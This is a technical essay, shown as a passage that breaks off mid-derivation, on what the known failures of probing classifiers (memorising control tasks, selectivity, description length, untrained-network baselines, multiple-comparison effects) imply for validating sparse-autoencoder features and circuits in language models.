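# What the failures of probing classifiers teach about validating sparse-autoencoder features and circuits

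## Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits, and what each claims to show

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs by examining their activations, the numbers they compute along the way. Between about 2016 and 2021, researchers who worked on language models mostly did this with probes, small classifiers that predict a linguistic property from a model's activations. More recent work relies heavily on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of candidate features, and on circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Probing researchers themselves showed that a successful probe can mislead in several ways. Although sparse autoencoders and circuits are different tools, researchers who use them also infer what a network represents or does from measurements of its activations, and can go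 wrong at the same step.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and a series of layers updates that list, partly by drawing in information from other tokens. An activation is the list, or vector, that the network computes at one layer for one token. Most probing studies examined BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. In its smaller standard version, each activation has 768 numbers, none of them labeled.

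A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some layer of BERT holds information about parts of speech. The researcher takes sentences in which linguists have already tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on, runs them through the network, and stores the activation for each word at that layer. Each stored activation, paired with its tag, is one training example. The network stays frozen and only the probe's weights change. The simplest probe is linear: it multiplies the activation h by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and turns the result into probabilities over the tags:

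ŷ = softmax(W h + b)

The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences. If the accuracy is high, the tag is decodable, meaning a readout can predict it from the activations, whether or not the network uses that information. A readout is any fitted map from activations to an interpretation, such as a probe or one of the dictionaries described below.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the network, the network's training data, and the labelled data used to train the probe. Researchers usually want to treat the score as a fact about the network alone, and much of the later trouble with probing arises because the other three factors also affect it.

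Researchers studying BERT from 2018 to 2021 drew confident conclusions from such scores. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) recounts that probes indicated that BERT's activations contain enough syntactic information to recover full parse trees with good precision. Some studies also reported an order across layers, with parts of speech and sentence structure in earlier layers and semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) in later ones. That order resembled the hand-built language-processing pipelines of earlier decades. Belinkov notes that researchers took good accuracy as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of how "readable" or "extractable" a property was, often without defining these words. They took poor accuracy to mean that the property was absent. A few also treated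 a good score as evidence of how the network performs its own task.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only test for a property that someone has thought of and labelled in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. Researchers use SAEs because individual neurons are hard to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

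An SAE is a model that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. It first encodes the activation x:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc is a learned constant vector, and f is a function that sets many entries to zero. A common choice for f replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, and a latent is active on a token when its entry is above zero. The SAE then decodes:

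x ≈ x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds, and the entry in z sets how much of it to add. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries of z, which penalizes every active latent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Counting the active latents would express the aim more directly, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gradient of such a count is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. Designers usually also fix the length of each direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink the entries of z, lengthen the directions to compensate, and lower its penalty without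 becoming any sparser. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries for each activation.

The dictionary often has many times more directions than the activation has dimensions. With activations of 768 numbers and a sixteenfold expansion, there are 12,288 latents. The reason is superposition. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, and a network can store features along these with little interference if only a few are present at once. A dictionary with only 768 entries could not list them all. With the larger dictionary, however, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation as a sum of directions, and the sparsity requirement selects among them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that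 dictionary methods can return interpretable directions even where it is absent.

The loss used to train an SAE has no term for meaning. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether the SAE has recovered some particular structure is a separate question. The neutral word for a unit of an SAE is therefore "latent". Researchers call it a "feature" when they take it to stand for something in the network.

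Researchers describe latents after training the autoencoder. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods for doing this into input-based and output-based. In input-based methods, a researcher collects the passages that activate a latent most strongly and asks a person or a language model what they have in common. In output-based methods, the researcher compares the latent's direction with the model's output vocabulary to see which words it promotes. One latent in the survey is active on a passage about cooking starch and promotes "food", "Foods" and "consumer", so "food" is a natural description.

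An automated interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can use such a description to predict where the latent is active in new text. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples, and they ask for tests on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the positive cases but lack the property. For the food latent, a hard negative could be a passage about heating metal in a furnace.

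### Circuits and ablation

Probes and SAEs are used to study what an activation contains, while circuits are used to explain how a network produces a behaviour. Researchers represent the network's computation as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges show which component feeds into which. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that researchers claim produces the behaviour.

The standard example of a circuit involves attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Given a sequence such as "A B … A", language models tend to predict B. In the proposed circuit, a head in an early layer records in the activation at B that the preceding token was A. When A appears again, a head in a later layer attends to the position with this information and copies B forward as the prediction. A circuit's nodes can also be latents, as in attribution graphs,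 which trace how latents influence one another on a single prompt.

To test a circuit, researchers use ablation: they remove a component, direction or latent, or replace its value, and measure what changes. Ferrando and colleagues list several choices of replacement value. A researcher can insert zeros, the component's average over many inputs, its value on one other input, or its value on an input with added noise. Zeros and noise can push the network into states that it never enters on real text, and the damage then reveals little about the component's normal job. For a latent, the usual edit changes the activation only by the difference that the latent makes:

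x′ = x + W_dec (z′ − z)

In this formula, z′ is z with the chosen latent altered. The edit preserves the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the researcher does not mistake the effect of reconstruction error for the effect of the latent.

If removing a circuit by ablation makes a behaviour fail, this suggests that the circuit is necessary for that behaviour. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, researchers instead remove everything outside it and measure faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour.

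### Four claims of rising strength

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is plural but the noun just before the verb is singular. To give "are" a higher probability than "is", a language model has to register that the subject is plural. A researcher who studies the model's activation at "cabinet" could make four claims about grammatical number.

The most modest is that number is decodable there. A probe that predicts it well on new sentences supports this.

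The claim that training put the information there is stronger. A network with random weights still preserves much of the information in its input, and a probe can use it. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering that requires a comparison, which for this claim must include a network that could not have learned the property.

Another claim is that the network uses the information, which means that removing or changing it alters the output in the way the claim predicts. If a researcher edits the activation from plural to singular and changes nothing else, probability should move from "are" to "is". Even high probe accuracy cannot settle this, because the network's later layers may not use the activation as the probe does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish represented from used information in *Mechanistic Interpretability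 Needs a Logic of Inference*, and point out that neuroscientists had to make this distinction for brain recordings.

The most ambitious claim is that a particular latent or circuit is the unit that carries a property such as grammatical number. An ablation that changes the verb does not establish this, because the latent might instead carry the identity of the word "keys" or a general signal that a verb is due, and removing it could change the verb in any of these cases. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and to derive predictions that would separate one account of its role from another. Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "validation is not identification", since good faithfulness or a large ablation effect singles out the responsible unit only under further assumptions, which they want authors to state.

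The claims are ordered by how much evidence each needs, but they don't form a strict chain of implication. For example, a trained network may well use the identity of the current word even though an untrained network's activations also contain it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar diagnosis using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions by the evidence they need. Associations in observed data rank lowest, followed by the effects of interventions, then counterfactuals about what would have happened in one specific case under an intervention that nobody carried out. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher level. The table compares common interpretations of each result with what the result shows without further tests. The rows on SAEs, scores and circuits follow Joshi and colleagues, and the row on probes follows Barez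 and colleagues.

| Result | Common reading | What it shows without further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate probe | The network uses the property | A readout predicts the property on held-out data |
| Trained SAE | The latents correspond to a unique set of concepts | A sparse dictionary rebuilds the training activations with little error |
| High automated interpretability score | The latent stands for the concept in its description | The description predicts where the latent is active in held-out text |
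| Circuit that passes an ablation test | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

The gap is easy to overlook because researchers use the word "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally matters to it, so calling a latent a feature in their sense claims that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues apply the word to any subspace, without claiming anything about its meaning. A reader who sees "we found a feature for plural nouns" cannot tell from that sentence alone which sense the writer intends.

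Some purposes need only the modest claim. Barez and colleagues observe that a monitor that flags dangerous internal states works if the danger is decodable. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a latent can remain useful for steering a model even when the account of its role is wrong.

Probing research exposed four failures, each of which undermines a different claim. First, a probe can read out a property that the rest of the network ignores, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the property. Amnesic probing tests for use by deleting the property from the activations. Second, a flexible readout can find structure almost anywhere, for instance by memorising which tag goes with which word, so its success doesn't show that the activations themselves make the property decodable. Control tasks measure this problem with random labels. Third, weak baselines hide how well an untrained network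 or a much simpler method would have scored, so a high score doesn't show that training put the information there. Fourth, a readout can succeed by following an artifact of the dataset, such as a word that happens to accompany one label, so its success doesn't show that it decodes the property the researcher named.

Researchers who study SAEs and circuits often claim to have found the unit that carries a property, which probing researchers seldom did. That claim is open to all four failures. A latent labelled with a concept may track a surface cue instead, or it may carry information that later layers ignore. Large dictionaries add to the risk because, among thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. Joshi and colleagues compare this to the familiar problem of testing many hypotheses on high-dimensional data.

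## Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe gets its weights from labelled examples, so its score depends on what it learned from the labels as well as on what the activations contain. Suppose a layer produces a different activation for every word in every sentence. Each activation then in principle identifies the text behind it, so any property of the text is a function of the activation, and a probe flexible enough to represent that function can learn it from enough examples. This applies to parts of speech and also to arbitrary tags that a researcher has made up. Hewitt and Liang (2019) write in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that, given such a lossless encoding, an expressive probe "with enough training data can learn any task".

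Testing the probe on new sentences does not remove the problem, because the same words appear in them. A probe that has memorised that "table" is a noun will tag it correctly in new sentences, as long as the activation identifies the word. Its accuracy then shows only that word identity is decodable.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their control task keeps the sentences and the set of 45 part-of-speech tags, but gives each distinct word in the vocabulary a tag drawn at random, with common tags drawn more often. Every occurrence of the word then carries that tag. "Table" might become a past-tense verb throughout the corpus, and "ran" a preposition. A researcher trains a fresh probe of the same design on these labels. It can succeed only by recognising each word and recalling its tag, and on words that were missing from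 the training data it can only guess. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that use context above a layer of context-free word vectors. They trained the probes on about 40,000 English sentences with hand-annotated grammar. The table gives accuracies in percent for a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

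| ELMo layer | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contextual | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First contextual | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Second contextual | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Second contextual | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On the first contextual layer, the two probes score almost the same on the real task. But the probe with a hidden layer would have scored above 90% for almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 is weak evidence about how the activations are organised. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. A control score measures how well a probe could have done by memorising, not how the probe trained on real tags reached its answers.

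Making the probe's hidden layer drastically smaller raised selectivity on the model's first layer from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Selectivity also reverses the ranking of ELMo's layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from the first contextual layer than from the second. The linear probe is likewise 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes exploit word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer because that layer is closer to the word vectors. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from better access to word identity.

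### The case for the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of restraining probes at all. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T, such as the part of speech, and the representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss can never fall below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the smallest loss gives the tightest bound, so on this view restricting a probe makes the estimate worse.

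Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language includes having memorised its words. Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe often mislabelled singular names such as "Systems" in a company's title as plural, and they suspected that it was flexible enough to rely on the final "s". Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more flexible probes make fewer errors overall, so a simpler probe would mislead more often.

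Their argument has an awkward consequence, which they state openly. Processing data can lose information but never add any. If BERT gives every sentence its own activations, its computation can in principle be reversed, so nothing is lost either, and

I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

where S is the sentence. BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text does. The same reasoning covers an untrained network, provided it keeps sentences distinct. Mutual information thus cannot express what probing researchers hoped to learn, which is whether the network has put the property into a more usable form. Pimentel and colleagues concede this. They recommend that the field study "ease of extraction" and add that they do not attempt to define it.

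Their experiments support the same conclusion. They compared multilingual BERT with context-free word vectors in eleven languages, using the strongest probes they could train. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five. The estimated gain was negative in the other six, although the true gain cannot be negative because BERT's activations also identify the word. With finite data, even a powerful probe partly measures how easy the property is to learn.

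### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) introduced a workable measure of that ease. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both hold the activations x₁ to xₙ, but only the sender has the labels y₁ to yₙ. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. A good probe shortens the message because labels it predicts confidently take few bits to send. The receiver does not have the probe, though, so the description length must also include the bits needed to convey it.

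In the online version, both sides train the same probe as the labels arrive. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible tags. Both sides train a probe on those labels, the sender uses it to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on up to the last point t_S = n:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^(S−1) log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

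Here θᵢ stands for the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. If the activations make a property easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the rest of the message is short. Memorising one word at a time pays off late, and the total grows. A second version charges for the weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The first term measures how far the distribution β over the trained weights is from a prior α that both sides agreed on beforehand. The expectation is over weights drawn from β. The two versions gave similar results.

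Description length separates real from random labels where accuracy fails. On ELMo's context-free layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on the random labels and only 93.7% on the real ones. The description length, measured with the online code, was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on that layer with ten probe designs. The random labels had higher accuracy in eight of them but a shorter description length in none.

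Description length, like plain accuracy, ranks ELMo's first contextual layer above its second. The real tags take 96 kilobits to encode from the first layer and 115 from the second. Selectivity increases when word identity is harder to read from a layer, as it is from the second, while description length measures only how easily a probe can learn the tags. The control task also shows this difference in word identity, since its random labels take 515 kilobits from the first layer and 717 from the second. The measurements are therefore compatible, and which layer represents parts of speech better depends on which of these properties the researcher means by "better".

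### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang built the control task so that, in their words, only the probe itself could learn it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested that premise on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. If the probe alone learned the task, control accuracy should not fall when random weights replace the trained ones. Instead it fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe. For their own method, which trains a short prefix of vectors and reads the answer from the model's next-token prediction, it fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. The trained weights evidently contributed to accuracy on the random control task, presumably by making words easier to tell apart.

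Selectivity can be low or negative because the control task is easy. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that selectivity rose steadily during training but stayed negative throughout for two syntactic properties, the length and depth of dependency links between words. Those properties depend on context, while the control task requires only word identity, which a linear probe can read directly from the activations. Selectivity is most reliable for comparing different probes on the same activations. Comparisons between layers or networks also reflect differences in how easily a probe can read word identity.

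Random labels should be assigned according to the shortcut the researcher suspects. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that word-level controls do not apply to its probes, because none of the test words occur in the training data and memorising words would not help. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have succeeded by working out where in a chain of reasoning an activation came from. One control there assigns a random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Even for ordinary probes, researchers do not use control tasks consistently. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that the control-task standard "has not reached" the construction it examines, and runs controls with random labels and random directions.

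### The same freedom in a dictionary

Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels, so it may look immune to this failure. The labels come in afterwards, when a researcher matches latents to concepts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a widely used test: for each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, fit a small logistic probe to every latent separately and record the best loss. Each of these probes has only a weight w and a constant b, but the full search is

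min over i, w, b of the loss when predicting y from w zᵢ + b

so the index i of the latent is a fitted parameter too. In the terms of description length, naming one latent out of 16,384 costs 14 bits. That is little compared with an ordinary linear probe. With 768 weights and only 300 examples, a linear probe can normally fit any labels perfectly on its training data, which no single latent can do.

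The freedom grows when researchers use more latents. Specifying a set of ten takes about 118 bits, before counting any weights. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) ranks latents by how much their mean activation differs between two classes, then trains a sparse logistic regression on the top ones. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, scores every latent against each concept and tunes how many to keep. Researchers can also use a probe to choose latents. To find latents for a word's first letter, *A is for Absorption* (2024) trains an ordinary linear probe and takes the latent whose encoder direction is closest to the probe's direction.

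Writing a description of a latent is a form of fitting to data, as training a probe is. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a language model receives ten documents on which a latent is active and ten on which it is not, and infers what the latent responds to. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty documents are active, and an English sentence can express far more distinctions than that. A capable model could probably find a description that fits even an arbitrary choice, so matching those twenty documents is little evidence that a description is right, and it has to be scored on new documents.

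### How good the best chance match is

The size of the selection effect is easy to estimate. Take m independent latents that have nothing to do with a concept, and n examples with random labels. The correlation between any one latent and the labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. The best latent therefore reaches a correlation of about

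√(2 ln m / n)

For 16,384 latents, 2 ln m is 19.4, so the largest correlation expected by chance is √(19.4 / 300), or about 0.25, with 300 examples and about 0.04 with 10,000. For a single latent tested on 300 examples, any correlation beyond 0.11 is significant at the 5% level. If that threshold were applied to all 16,384 latents, about 820 would pass even if all of them were unrelated to the label.

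The formula slightly overstates the maximum at these sizes. Latents in a real dictionary are also correlated, which lowers the effective number of draws, and many are active so rarely that the normal approximation is poor. The formula still shows that the number of labelled examples matters far more than the number of latents. Because m enters only through its logarithm, going from 16,384 latents to a million raises the estimate at 300 examples only from 0.25 to 0.30.

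Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) give a real example of almost this size in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They ran GPT-2 on 300 prompts of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and looked for latents that differ between failures and successes. Their dictionary had 24,576 latents, for which the formula gives a best chance correlation of 0.26. The top latent's effect size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76, so chance selection cannot explain it. After the Holm correction, which tightens the significance threshold for the number of tests, 146 latents remained significant.

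Even so, the top latent was active almost only on the 45 prompts that mention "the keys", of which GPT-2 failed 42, so it was not a detector of failure. Its catalogue description concerns cryptographic keys. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts, it ranked first in only one of five runs. The ten best latents had nearly equal effect sizes, so a slightly different sample could easily reorder them. The correction had established that an association existed, but not which latent, if any, was responsible for it.

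They also trained a sparse probe on a fixed set of top-ranked latents and scored it by cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used once as the test set. If they ranked the latents using all 300 prompts, as their description suggests, the ranking already included the test prompts, and the score is too high. The latents need to be selected again in each round, using only that round's training data.

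### Controls in sparse-autoencoder studies

The simplest protection is to choose latents on some of the data and measure them on the rest, as several SAE studies do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, choose latents on 7,063 prompts and make all their measurements on another 1,755. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) selects latents on one half of each topic's documents and estimates their contributions on the other half. For 432 image-classification tasks, *SPARC* (2025) uses the same one-latent probes as the 61-task test and picks the best latent for each task on a validation set.

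Other studies correct for the number of tests. *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for signs of virulence inside protein-structure models, tests all 12,288 latents and limits the expected share of false discoveries among those it reports. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents built to have the same correlations with one another but no link of their own to the labels. A latent counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label better than its copy by a wide enough margin. Of 512 latents from a small model, 129 passed as predictors of sentiment in film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, since a latent can carry some signal and still miss the threshold. The reported classifier accuracy of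 77.4% was measured on the training data.

Random-label controls appear to be rarer. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran one on a dictionary of about 32,000 latents. They compared a chat model's answers to introspective questions with its answers to practical ones, such as requests for recipes, then shuffled the answers between the two groups 200 times. After each shuffle, they recorded the largest difference in mean activation across all latents, to show how large a difference could arise by chance and compare it with the largest difference between the real groups.

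This control checks whether the search succeeded by luck. It does not test for word-level memorisation, the concern behind the original control task, because shuffling whole answers breaks the link between words and labels. A closer counterpart would give each word type a random label and measure how well a sparse probe can predict it from the latents. Some latents, such as the one for "keys", respond to a single word, so a probe that uses enough of them could act as a lookup table.

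## Untrained networks as a baseline

Random labels show how much of a score a readout can achieve by fitting alone. To find out how much comes from the network's training, researchers keep the original labels, give the network random weights, and rerun the whole analysis to see whether it still produces an explanation. The randomised network serves as a null model because, by construction, it lacks the structure that the researcher claims to have found. If it scores about as well as the trained network, the original score is not evidence that training produced the property.

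The analysis has to be redone on the untrained network with a new probe, or with a new SAE and new descriptions of its latents. A probe fitted to the trained network would fail on the untrained one simply because their directions differ, and almost any result would then look learned.

### Random encoders in probing

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) included untrained networks in a comparison of sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. They trained a probe on 100,000 sentences for each of ten tasks. The table gives the percentage accuracy on four of these tasks for one encoder design, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe that uses the plain average of the encoder's input word vectors.

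| Task | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained on English–French translation | Average of word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 88.8 | 58.3 | 91.6 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| Number of the subject | 85.8 | 90.3 | 82.1 |
| Whether someone has swapped one noun or verb for another | 73.3 | 73.2 | 54.2 |

The untrained encoder preserved the identity of words much better than the trained one, and word identity helps a lot on the other tasks. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can succeed without finding the main verb. The encoder was also only partly untrained. Its own weights were random, but its input vectors came from fastText, a set of word vectors already trained on text, and such vectors contain information about tense and number.

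The average of the word vectors scores close to chance on the swapped-word task, so word vectors alone cannot explain performance on it. Yet the untrained encoder came within 0.3 points of six of its seven trained versions. Conneau and colleagues attribute this result to biases in the architecture. An untrained convolutional encoder with the same word vectors scored only 61.4 on this task and 17.1 on word content, so a null model needs the same architecture as the network under study.

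*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares an untrained recurrent network, whose word vectors are also random, with a language model trained on 63 million sentences, and varies how many labelled sentences the probe receives. The table shows part-of-speech accuracy (%) for the first layer above the word vectors, next to a baseline that gives every word its most frequent tag.

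| Share of the labels used | Untrained network | Trained language model | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

Training the network seems to add only three points when the probe gets all the labels, but it adds twenty when the probe gets 1% of them, and the untrained network then falls below the baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to name a nearby word from the activation, and the probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one. Training the network therefore mostly reduced the number of labels the probe needed, which description length also measures.

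In their untrained network, the first layer gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than the second, 93.7% against 90.5%. Researchers had found the same order in trained translation models, where readers could easily mistake it for a division of labour that the network had learned.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding test on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with four variants:

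- The model at step 0 has its original random weights from before training.
- One re-randomised model has new random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
- Another has the same kind of random weights in its layers but keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.
- The control keeps the trained layers but receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word looks different every time it occurs.

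For each variant, they trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latent activations, on activations from several layers, using 100 million tokens of text. They set k to 32 and used 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and gave each latent an automated interpretability score. A language model received passages with some tokens marked and judged from the latent's description whether the marks fell on tokens where the latent is active. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

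The randomised models scored close to the trained ones, and both scored far above the control. The pattern held across model sizes, with a second scoring method, and when Heap and colleagues varied the size and sparsity of the SAEs on one model and trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two others. Standard measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar. Another common test replaces the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how well the network then predicts text. This test is uninformative for a random network, which predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

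The scores were also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues deliberately trained poor SAEs, with twice as many latents as dimensions and only four latents active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed activations clearly worse, but their interpretability scores were similar.

### What the average score hides

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents differed in kind, and measured how many distinct tokens each one responds to. For a given latent, let p_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t in the passages that activate it most. The token entropy is

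H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that is active only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise.

A latent with low entropy, which responds to few different tokens, is easy to describe. In the randomised models, scores fell as entropy rose. The trained models also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still scored well, as a latent for a concept should. A mean over 100 latents hides this group. The comparison between networks would be more informative if it covered only high-entropy latents, or plotted scores against entropy as Heap and colleagues did for the largest model.

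Descriptions can make latents seem more abstract than they are. One latent, from layer 24 of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with random layers, is active on the word "tasks" in all its top examples, but its description mentions nouns for "tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished". A passage about duties that never uses the word "tasks" would be a good hard negative for this label.

### Properties that a random network lacks

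Other researchers have found clear differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, one group made a random network by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of a one-layer transformer, which preserves the distribution of the weights. An SAE trained on this network had many latents for single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". The rest were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone supplies.

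This is compatible with Heap and colleagues' results. Both groups found single-token latents in random networks, but the earlier group looked specifically for other kinds of latents, and relied on inspection rather than a score. It also made an argument that does not depend on the baseline. SAE training never uses the part of the network after the activation, so if a latent that is active on Arabic script also makes Arabic characters more likely in the output, the SAE cannot have produced that agreement by fitting patterns in the text.

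Board games allow a sharper comparison because the researcher can list in advance what a good dictionary should contain. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers trained only on lists of moves from chess or Othello games. It checked the latents against facts such as "there is a knight on f3", using two measures based on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. Coverage takes the highest F1 score any latent achieves for each fact, then averages these scores across facts. Board reconstruction first finds latents that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, then uses them to predict the whole board in 1,000 others.

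| Readout | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The position of a piece usually depends on many earlier moves, so a latent that responds to one token cannot track it. This is probably why the trained and random networks score differently here, although they did not on automated interpretability. The random network's coverage is above zero partly because even a latent that is active on every position gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for a fact that holds in a fraction p of positions, which is 0.33 when p is 0.2. Another reason is that coverage uses the best of several thousand latents for each fact. The random network scores almost zero on reconstruction,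 which requires high precision and tests it on new games. The comparison does not include a linear probe on the random network, so we cannot tell how much of the probe's 0.98 is due to training.

### Whether the SAE is wrong about a random network

One could reply that the SAE makes no mistake on a random network, because the sparse structure it finds is really there. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and support it with a simple model. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few directions, chosen by a sparse vector z, plus a little noise ε:

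x = D z + ε

Each column of D is one direction. A layer that multiplies x by any matrix W produces

W x = (W D) z + W ε

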